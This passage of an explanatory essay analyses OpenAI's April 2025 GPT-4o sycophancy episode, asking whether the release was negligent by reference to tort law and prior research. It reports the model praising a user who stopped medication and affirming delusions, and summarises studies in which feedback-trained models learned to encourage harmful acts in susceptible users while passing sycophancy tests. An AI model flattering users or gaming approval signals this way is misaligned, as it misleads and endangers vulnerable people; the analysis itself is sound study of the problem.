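# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the question of developer negligence

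## What sycophancy and negligence mean

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon reported that it flattered them and endorsed almost anything they wrote. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists several examples: praise for a business plan to sell literal "shit on a stick", approval for someone who had stopped taking their medication, and an hour-long conversation in which, by the user's account, the model came to insist that they were a divine messenger. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions it places before every conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. These dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two public explanations. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,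 put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI's conduct could be judged in three ways. Negligence means that the company failed to take the care a reasonable developer would have taken before releasing the update to so many people. Reasonable error means that the decision turned out badly although OpenAI took due care in making it. Good remedial conduct means that OpenAI behaved well once it knew what it had released. This last verdict is compatible with either of the others, because a quick withdrawal does little to show whether the release was careful. A driver who runs a red light, hits a cyclist, and then stops, calls an ambulance and tells the police exactly what happened has behaved well since the collision but was still negligent at the junction. If the brakes had failed without warning, the driver would deserve the same credit for what they did afterwards and no blame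 for the crash. A single decision cannot be both negligent and a reasonable error, but OpenAI made several decisions that week, and the verdict may differ between them.

### Sycophancy and its forms

Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or of their interests. Researchers arrived at this broad definition in stages. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you "short-term happy". It next describes the 2022 observation by Perez and colleagues that language models repeat a user's preferred answers back to them, and then the definition by Sharma and colleagues that became standard, under which a sycophantic model favours responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Some researchers still use a narrower definition because it is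 easier to measure. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), for example, covers only changes to a factual answer in response to the user's opinion.

The simplest form of sycophancy is dropping a correct factual answer to agree with the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an example in which a user asserts that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, although it would otherwise have answered 6. If the model would have answered 5 whoever was asking, the mistake would be bad arithmetic rather than sycophancy.

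A second form is praise for poor work, and the business plan above is a clear example. The assessment is far more generous than the idea deserves, though it contains no plain error such as a false sum. The central claim of *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* is that exaggerated praise ("You are fantastic") and agreement with false claims are distinct behaviours inside a model. If this is right, a developer who trains away one may leave the other unchanged.

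The most serious form of sycophancy is endorsing harmful beliefs or plans. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. Georgetown Law reports that ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for this kind of affirmation, which supports the person's actions, perspective or self-image rather than an explicit claim. A reply can be sycophantic in this way even when it contradicts the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer they were hoping for, "You did what's right for you".

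Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 leading models, which overall affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where a Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic model left people surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, these effects were roughly 25% and 10% respectively. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more. A definition therefore needs the clause about the user's interests as well as the one about truth, because the person harmed may be entirely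 satisfied with the product.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers measure quite different things under the name "sycophancy". A developer's model can therefore pass a sycophancy test built on sums and capital cities and still congratulate someone for abandoning their treatment.

The opposite mistake is to count every kind word as sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a response is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the response shifts towards that cue; and the shift degrades what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by leaving a false premise standing or dropping a needed warning. Condolences to a grieving user meet the first two conditions but not the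 third, as does a change of answer after the user has produced good new evidence. The trial of the rule covered only 48 items, so it is not yet an established instrument, but the distinction it draws seems right.

OpenAI had already made much the same distinction in its *Model Spec* (2025), its published statement of how its models should behave. The version in force during the episode is dated 11 April, two weeks before the update. Georgetown Law quotes the document's passage on sycophancy, under which the assistant should behave like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The *Model Spec* also concedes that OpenAI's production models did not yet fully meet it. A company's aspirations do not settle what the law or morality requires of it, but they make it hard for the company to claim it had never thought of the danger.

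### When flattery misleads

Whether a flattering model deceives anyone depends on how deception is defined. In the everyday sense, a deceiver knows the truth and means to hide it, and it is doubtful that a language model knows or means anything in that sense. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this difficulty by defining deception by its pattern and effects, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. It counts sycophancy as one variety, in which the other outcome is the user's approval. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), which draws on research into human communication, treats flattery as close to deception but not the same, since a flatterer may exaggerate or leave out faults without stating a falsehood.

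A reply can mislead without containing a false sentence, so the disagreement matters less than it appears. "I'm proud of you" is not a claim about radio signals, but a person with a delusion may still come away more confident that the signals are real, and the reply will have helped produce that false belief. On a sensible reading, flattery by a machine misleads the user when the user can reasonably take the reply as an assessment, the assessment is more favourable than the facts support, and the excess is part of a regular pattern that comes from training the model to please. Enthusiasm about a good poem is not misleading by this definition, nor is a compliment the user has asked for as a game.

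The first of those conditions matters a great deal. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice influenced people more when they thought the adviser was objective, and people often come to a chatbot for an outside opinion. As for intention, the philosopher Cody Turner, in a talk announced on Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, takes up Aristotle's distinction between the obsequious person, who simply wants to please, and the flatterer, who seeks some advantage. Turner holds that AI can show both vices. A model doesn't gain financially from flattery, but its developer may well gain when users enjoy the product and return to it. A negligence claim concerns the developer's care, so it doesn't depend on what, if anything, the model intends.

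### How a developer trains and adjusts a chat model

A chat model starts as a base model. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a dependable assistant. OpenAI describes two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

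A reward signal is a score for a model's response, and a developer normally combines several, such as scores for accuracy, helpfulness, safety and how much users like the response. The weights matter as much as the signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user submits a weak poem. An honest critique scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for how much users like it, while a gushing reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the critique wins by 0.78 to 0.50. If accuracy carries only 40%, the gushing reply wins by 0.70 to 0.54. The model can therefore learn to flatter without anyone instructing it to or wanting it to. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

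Before a general release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version while others keep the old one. The company compares their ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. This shows what people like, but it is a poor way to learn whether the advice helped them, because someone misled by a reply usually doesn't know it and may well press thumbs-up.

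The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, often without the user seeing them. It is a much cruder control than training, but the developer can rewrite it without retraining the model. This let OpenAI act within hours on the Sunday night, before it fully returned to the older model.

### Negligence in law

Negligence in the United States is mostly a matter of state law, and California's is a natural starting point because OpenAI has its headquarters there. California judges usually break a negligence claim into four elements: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused the injury, and the plaintiff suffered harm. The standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), condenses these into three things the plaintiff must prove: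 that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care. The default favours plaintiffs, because everyone must use ordinary care unless public policy clearly supports an exception. A jury normally decides whether the defendant breached that duty. Under the companion instruction, *401. Basic Standard of Care*, reproduced by the law firm Nakase Wade, jurors compare the defendant with a reasonably careful person in the same situation, and they can consider failures to act as well as acts. A claim can still fail on causation, even where the carelessness is plain. The user who wrote about radio signals had, by their own account, already stopped their medication when ChatGPT congratulated them, so a court would want to know what the reply changed. Without harm there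 is no claim, however reckless the conduct. OpenAI could therefore have been careless in April 2025 and still owe nothing to most of the people who used the update.

The best-known account of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case concerned the sinking of a barge, the Anna C, in New York harbour in January 1944. Two men from a tug had adjusted the barge's mooring lines badly. It broke loose with five others and struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge below the waterline. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man in charge of it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for the bargee's absence.

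Judge Learned Hand answered that no general rule was possible, because the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Care is lacking if

B < P × L

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it guards against, discounted by the chance of that harm. Hand added that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the burden side is real. But in a crowded wartime harbour, in daylight working hours, with barges constantly on the move, he thought it fair to require someone aboard. The owner therefore bore a share of the loss from the sinking. It bore none of the loss from the collision, since the bargee's presence would not have prevented that.

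The formula calls for some caution. Hand wrote that it would "possibly" help clarify the idea, and courts seldom have figures to put in it. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so the fair comparison is between the burden of a precaution and how much it would have reduced the expected harm. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the modern summary of American tort law, lists the three variables as "primary factors" without the algebra. As quoted in *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of an open casebook from H2O, it also applies the word "foreseeable" to both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

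Custom does not settle whether someone was negligent either. Hand cited an 1843 decision against the owners of a schooner who had left nobody on board, as was the custom in that harbour. But he left open whether custom might determine if the bargee could be ashore at night. By analogy, what rival developers tested for in April 2025 is evidence of what reasonable care involved, but not proof, because a whole industry can be careless.

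### Moral negligence, recklessness and reasonable error

Moral negligence is the same failure of care treated as a ground for blame instead of compensation, and it doesn't require an injury. Two people who read their messages while driving are equally careless even if only one of them hits somebody. It is hard to explain how anyone can deserve blame for a risk that never crossed their mind. According to a criminal-law casebook on H2O, this worry about punishment leads many jurisdictions to require more for criminal negligence than for a civil claim. The most persuasive reply is that the ignorance came from an earlier failure the person could have avoided, because they didn't look when looking was easy and other people's safety depended on it. Without such a failure, the case for blame is weak. A similar problem arises in companies, where one team can know of a danger that the people who approve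 a launch never hear about, though the company is partly responsible for that ignorance.

Recklessness differs from negligence in what the person was aware of. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a negligent person as one who should have been aware of such a risk. The risk must be unjustifiable as well as substantial. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which follows the code, gives the example of a surgeon, who may knowingly run a substantial risk for a proper purpose without being reckless. These are criminal definitions, but the distinction also works well enough for moral judgement.

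Suppose a bargee goes ashore and his barge sinks in a storm. He was reckless if he had read the storm warning and went for a drink anyway. He was negligent if he never checked the forecast, even though storms are common on that coast and the forecast is posted on the pier. He made a reasonable error if he checked the forecast, doubled his lines, and left for an hour on a calm day, and a freak squall sank the barge.

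For that reason, the fair way to judge each of OpenAI's decisions is by what the company knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, on the day it made the decision. Hand's survey of earlier cases includes one in which a bargee was away for the night when a storm arose, and the court excused the vessel because "no danger was apparently then to be apprehended". This rule limits what later evidence can prove against OpenAI. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues appeared in *Science* in March 2026, so they can help to show how much harm sycophancy does but not what a developer should have known eleven months earlier. When OpenAI wrote on 2 May 2025 that launching the update had been "the wrong call", it already knew the outcome, and a careful decision can still turn out to be wrong. But the rule does not excuse a developer that chose not to look. If an inexpensive test in the week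 before 24 April would have exposed the problem, then the problem was knowable, whether or not anyone ran the test.

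## What was known about sycophancy before April 2025

In July 2025 Georgetown Law listed questions that OpenAI had left unanswered about the April update, beginning with what the company had known beforehand about the risks of sycophancy. Part of the answer had been published years earlier. More came out in November 2025, when the *New York Times* published an investigation based on interviews with OpenAI's staff.

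Some warnings count more heavily against OpenAI than others. Its staff could have read the public research, but the people who trained the update may not have. Other warnings came from inside the company, which makes it harder for OpenAI to claim it did not know. The most serious warnings were about GPT-4o itself, because a developer that has seen signs of a fault in its own product can hardly argue that the research was about other companies' products.

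### The public research

The idea began as an argument, without experimental evidence. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (September 2021), Cotra imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave in interviews and trials, and may well choose a sycophant who keeps the child happy while the company goes to ruin. Cotra argued that a developer who trains a model on human approval is in much the same position, because people sometimes approve of things that only look good. For example, a financial adviser model that earns approval when its customers make a lot of money might learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look wonderful for a while. Cotra was writing about far more powerful systems than GPT-4o, but she described the basic mechanism three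 and a half years before the update.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, a rival developer, created a test for sycophancy. Each item is a short biography in which a user states their views on politics, philosophy or language-processing research, followed by a question and two possible answers. The score is the share of answers that match the user's views, so a model answering at random would score about 50%. Anthropic put the questions online for anyone to use. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports rerunning the test on three models with fully public training stages, whose finished versions scored between 92% and 94%. Those figures don't measure GPT-4o's sycophancy, but they show how clearly the test can detect the behavior.

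The test was artificial, since few people begin a conversation with a chatbot by describing their philosophy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in more ordinary conversations. They asked for comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, with and without a remark such as "I really like the poem". The assistants' feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the work and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. When the researchers responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes abandoned it, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%, although GPT-4 was affected less than the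 others.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the ratings that developers train on. They took 15,000 pairs of responses that human raters had already compared, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A shows more of a feature than response B, −1 if it shows less, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α is the weight of that feature in the raters' choices, and σ converts the total into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

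A further experiment used 266 common misconceptions to test a preference model, a program that developers train partly on human ratings and then use to score a chatbot's responses. It scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters showed a similar pattern and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

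Training against the same preference model, however, increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. A careful reader in 2023 would have concluded that human ratings can reward flattery, but not that training on them must make a model far more flattering.

The closest precedent for what OpenAI did appeared in November 2024. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and gave it a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The chatbot had ordinary safety training and behaved well at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging violence, theft and drug use.

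The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them, while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. It also scored no worse than before on the public sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. Mixing in safety data did little to help, even when it made up 75% of the training material.

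The use of simulated users limits how much this proves. A language model invented the susceptible users under instructions to make them gullible or over-dependent, and a fairly small model supplied their ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledged the lack of real users and argued only that such feedback was plausible for some minorities of users. Their main experiments also rewarded the model for user approval alone, whereas OpenAI used thumbs data as one signal among several. Even so, they tested the type of feedback that OpenAI later added, and published a warning about it five months before the update.

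### What OpenAI knew from its own experience

OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotionally vulnerable users two years before ChatGPT existed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It traces the argument to 2020, when the app Replika was using OpenAI's technology to give people artificial friends. Many users fell in love with these companions, and some wrote that they needed them to manage depression or suicidal thoughts.

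Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

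Krueger told the newspaper that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The remark deserves some caution, because she made it in 2025, after the harm had become public, and because the original dispute concerned companionship and emotional dependence on another company's app. Her tests are better evidence, because they show that people at OpenAI had considered, and in a small way measured, what could happen when someone in distress trusts a language model. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats and told a journalist that it loved him. This started another discussion within OpenAI, about how misbehaving models might manipulate people.

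In August 2024, OpenAI warned about emotional reliance on GPT-4o in its safety report on the model, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024). Inquirer's news story *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact* (2024) quotes the report's observation that some early testers used language that "might indicate forming connections with the model". Attachment differs from sycophancy, but someone who regards a chatbot as a friend may be more likely to believe its compliments.

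In autumn 2024, OpenAI researchers joined a team at the MIT Media Lab to study users' emotional involvement with ChatGPT. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They collected 4,076 survey responses from users and ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs of emotional involvement. They also ran a 28-day randomised trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial compared text with two voice settings, one engaging and one emotionally distant, and compared personal conversation topics with impersonal ones and with no set topic.

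The heaviest users socialised less by the end of the trial and reported more emotional dependence and more problematic use. But Phang and colleagues could not show that ChatGPT was the cause, since participants chose how long to use it beyond the minimum, and lonelier or more dependent people may use it more. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished the trial. The trial did not vary how flattering the model was, and the more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

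The study led to a proposal to suggest breaks to people in very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team for it, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI set the proposal aside for several months. The sceptics' doubts about cause and effect were reasonable, but a break reminder is so mild that it needs little proof. The episode is weak evidence about sycophancy, because a break reminder would not have made the model less flattering.

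A more relevant finding appears in OpenAI's public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*, dated 21 March 2025. Emotional use was rare overall and concentrated in a small group, so it "may not be noticeable when averaging overall platform trends". A company that judges a new model by average ratings could therefore miss serious trouble among a few people. Phang and colleagues also cited the paper by Williams and colleagues in their introduction, as evidence that a model may use sycophancy and mirroring to raise its ratings, so at least some of OpenAI's researchers knew about the closest precedent before the update. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT* lists coverage of the study in Gizmodo, Vice and Business Insider, among others.

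OpenAI had also written a rule against sycophancy. The first draft of its Model Spec, from May 2024, included default behaviours such as expressing uncertainty and not trying to change anyone's mind, but the list reproduced in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* has no entry for sycophancy. The 12 February 2025 version has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* described as a response to criticism that AI models were too agreeable.

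OpenAI illustrated the rule with three examples. In one, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating McDonald's food in a hotel room, and the model breaks the rule if it praises the poem without mentioning that the poem ignores the traditional syllable count. The other two concern a definition of the electoral college and a question about which president the model prefers. In a related example, under the heading of honesty, the model should not tell a man who has cheated on his girlfriend that she is sure to forgive him. None of these users is delusional or in danger. OpenAI had recognised and named the tendency, but the section describes it as a threat to trust and useful feedback, and does not mention mental health.

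Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders began receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to several lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that this put the matter "on our radar" as a "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". His account suggests that the behaviour was unfamiliar, which helps OpenAI's case, but also that senior people knew of it about a month before the update.

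It is not clear how many emails there were or what the lieutenants did about them. The company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for psychological distress in conversations. They could have used the classifiers from the MIT study to look for it, since these already flagged signs of vulnerability and dependence in users, and mirroring by the model.

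On 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had "had discussions about risks related to sycophancy in GPT‑4o for a while". The company did not say when these discussions began, who took part or how serious they thought the risk was.

| Date | Warning | Grade | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Replika debate and Krueger's tests | Inside OpenAI | Distressed users, with an earlier model |
| 2021 | Cotra's argument | Public | Sycophancy in future systems |
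| 2022 | Test sets by Perez and colleagues | Public | Agreement with users' opinions |
| 2023 | Discussion after the Bing episode | Inside OpenAI | Manipulation by badly behaved models |
| October 2023 | Sharma and colleagues | Public | Sycophancy in five assistants |
| August 2024 | System Card | This very model, and public | Emotional reliance |
| November 2024 | Williams and colleagues | Public, and cited by OpenAI researchers | Training on user ratings |
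| February 2025 | Model Spec rule | Inside OpenAI, and public | Sycophancy in OpenAI's models |
| March 2025 | Study with MIT | Inside OpenAI, then public | Heavy and emotional use of ChatGPT |
| March 2025 | Emails from users | This very model | Grandiose conversations |
| Undated, before the update | Discussions "for a while" | This very model | Sycophancy |

Only the last entry is expressly about sycophancy in GPT-4o, and OpenAI has disclosed the least about it. The knowledge was also scattered. The well-being researchers had read Williams and colleagues, the people who wrote the Model Spec knew the rule, and senior executives had the emails, but nothing public shows that anyone had shown all of this to the people who trained the April update. That is a better excuse for individual employees than for the company.

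### How much was foreseeable

By late 2024, anyone who followed the research knew that people sometimes reward agreement over truth and that models learn what people reward. Williams and colleagues had also explained why ratings from users are riskier than ratings from paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, but users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and the model can learn to exploit it. OpenAI was about to add user ratings to the training of a model whose sycophancy its staff had already discussed. A competent team could have predicted that this would tend to make the model more sycophantic.

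It is much harder to say whether the size of the effect was predictable. Sharma and colleagues had found only modest effects in the rating data, training had increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others, and OpenAI's own GPT-4 had been the assistant least easily swayed by a user's wrong suggestion. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have tipped the balance when combined. A developer could know that one change was risky and still be surprised by how strong its effect was in combination with others.

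An article on the release in the newsletter Interconnects argued that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. It also called the choice of rater "important and understudied". OpenAI could say that nobody knew how large the effect would be, but a developer has more reason to test a change that is poorly understood, especially on a product with 500 million weekly users.

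Later research has complicated the view that human ratings cause sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that their three models were about as sycophantic before preference training as at the end. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found that raters preferred the more validating response more often overall, but by small margins of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points.

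These later results weaken the claim that any competent engineer would have known that thumbs data would make a model flatter its users. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a large exception on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare models' answers. The margin in favour of validation there rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. These voters resemble ChatGPT's users more closely than paid annotators do, and flattery can be especially harmful to someone who is wrong about a quarrel.

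The danger to vulnerable users is similarly disputed. In OpenAI's defence, Williams and colleagues had worked with simulated people, and the MIT study had found that emotional use was rare and that a more engaging voice did no measurable extra harm. The March emails came closest to a warning about delusions, and Kwon described even those as something new. On 2 May OpenAI said that the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was something it "didn't see as much even a year ago".

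That last point is not very persuasive. OpenAI had published a warning about emotional reliance on GPT-4o in August 2024 and was surveying its users about the subject by November. Even a rare vulnerability could also affect many people at this scale. If one user in a thousand were vulnerable, a modest figure invented for illustration, that would be half a million people a week. American courts generally ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the general kind of harm, not its extent or the exact way it came about. By that standard, OpenAI could have foreseen that a more sycophantic model would encourage some people in beliefs or plans that were bad for them. It is much less clear that it could have foreseen how many people this would affect, or how badly.

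### The problem of hindsight

One objection is that this evidence was selected with hindsight. OpenAI's employees worried about many risks between 2020 and 2025, including fraud, bias, cyberattacks and biological weapons. In a company that debates in memos and Slack messages, someone will have predicted almost anything that later goes wrong. An investigator who knows the outcome will find that prediction and ignore the hundreds of others that did not come true.

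The objection is valid for part of the record. Krueger's remark is a judgement after the event, and the Replika and Bing discussions look like warnings about sycophancy only to someone who already knows what happened in April 2025. It is less clear whether the objection holds for the emails. They now read like early reports of the same problem, but the leaders of a famous technology company presumably receive many strange emails, and Altman did at least ask people to look into it.

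The remaining warnings are harder to dismiss because they were specifically about sycophancy and came before the release. Sharma and colleagues had measured it in OpenAI's own products, and Williams and colleagues had shown how training on users' ratings could make it worse. Ten weeks before the release, OpenAI published a specific rule against it in the Model Spec. That rule was one of many, and publishing it did not mean OpenAI expected the next model to break it. But even without hindsight, it was clear that OpenAI regarded sycophancy as a fault, and its staff were already discussing that fault in this model.

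How much foresight a developer needs also depends on the precaution it is expected to take. Under Hand's formula, a cheap precaution is worth taking even against an unlikely harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sycophancy test costs $50,000 in staff time and a badly sycophantic release would do $10 million of harm. If the test were certain to catch the problem, it would be worth running whenever the chance of such a release exceeded 0.5%. If it caught the problem one time in five, the threshold would still be only 2.5%.

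The public tests were fallible, as the models that Williams and colleagues trained had shown. But those models showed their worst behaviour to only a minority of users, whereas the April update flattered people so openly that they noticed within days. Anthropic had tested for sycophancy since 2022, and the published question sets were free. The warnings available before April 2025 were therefore enough to justify testing for sycophancy, but they could hardly have justified the far more burdensome precaution of withholding a finished update without some sign of trouble in the update itself.

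## How the April update was trained to please users

By 2 May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch, all focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI wrote that it wanted the April update to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective". On this account, the model's flattery was an unintended result of several ordinary improvements.

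OpenAI's staff often test many small adjustments to the training process separately, merge them into one model and then evaluate that model for launch. The April changes included better use of user feedback and memory, fresher data, and others that OpenAI did not name. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but a developer learns little from separate tests about how changes interact. Ten changes can combine in 1,024 ways, far too many to test, though the developer needs to test only the combination it plans to release. It has to treat that combination as a new model, because it can't infer the model's behaviour from the earlier results.

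### The new signal and the old one

OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to existing signals that rewarded responses for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. It believed that the April changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

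OpenAI did not say what the primary signal was or whether anyone had deliberately reduced its weight. Adding a new signal reduces the relative influence of all the existing ones, so the primary signal would have lost influence even if nobody had.

It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs data was. On 29 April OpenAI described thumbs feedback as one way it teaches models to apply the Model Spec, as though this were routine. Three days later it called the signal "additional". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI had previously used the ratings indirectly, for example to find bad responses for its staff to correct, and first turned them into a direct reward in the April update, but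 the company has not said that this is what happened.

Reinforcement learning produces new responses that no user has rated, so a developer that wants to use thumbs-up ratings as a reward needs a way to predict them. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, an Interconnects article on the release, Lambert (2025) inferred that OpenAI had trained a second model to predict users' ratings and had used its predictions as the reward. The usual reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, so the user's mood and the difficulty of the question affect both answers equally. A single thumbs-up offers no such comparison, so a model trained on these ratings can give an answer credit for the user's good mood. Lambert thought that this reward had probably been too easy to exploit, since a model could raise its score by sounding more agreeable without becoming more useful. His account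 is an inference from what OpenAI published, though a reasonable one.

### How harmless changes can add up

An example with invented numbers makes OpenAI's explanation easier to follow. Suppose that a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs carry a share w of the weight and the primary signal carries the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

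candid = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds one third.

Suppose two teams each propose a change. The first adds the thumbs signal with a weight of 1, alongside a primary signal with a weight of 3. The second halves the primary signal's weight to 1.5 to make room for a signal that rewards up-to-date facts. Both answers score equally well on that signal, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

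| Training mix | Primary weight | Thumbs weight | w | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| First change only | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| Second change only | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both changes | 1.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Each team can truthfully report that candour still wins with its change. Only the merged model prefers flattery.

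Better memory could also make the flattering answer win. At w = 0.3 the candid answer scores slightly higher, 0.71 to 0.69. If the model can now use what it knows about the user to make its praise more personal, the flattering answer's thumbs score might rise from 0.9 to 1.0, which would put it ahead by 0.72 to 0.71. Without the thumbs signal, the same improvement in memory would have done no harm here, because nothing in the training would have rewarded more personal praise.

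A lead of a few hundredths sounds trivial, but training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about reinforcement learning that rewards high scores while penalising the model for drifting too far from where it began. Under ideal conditions, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by

e^(β × difference in reward)

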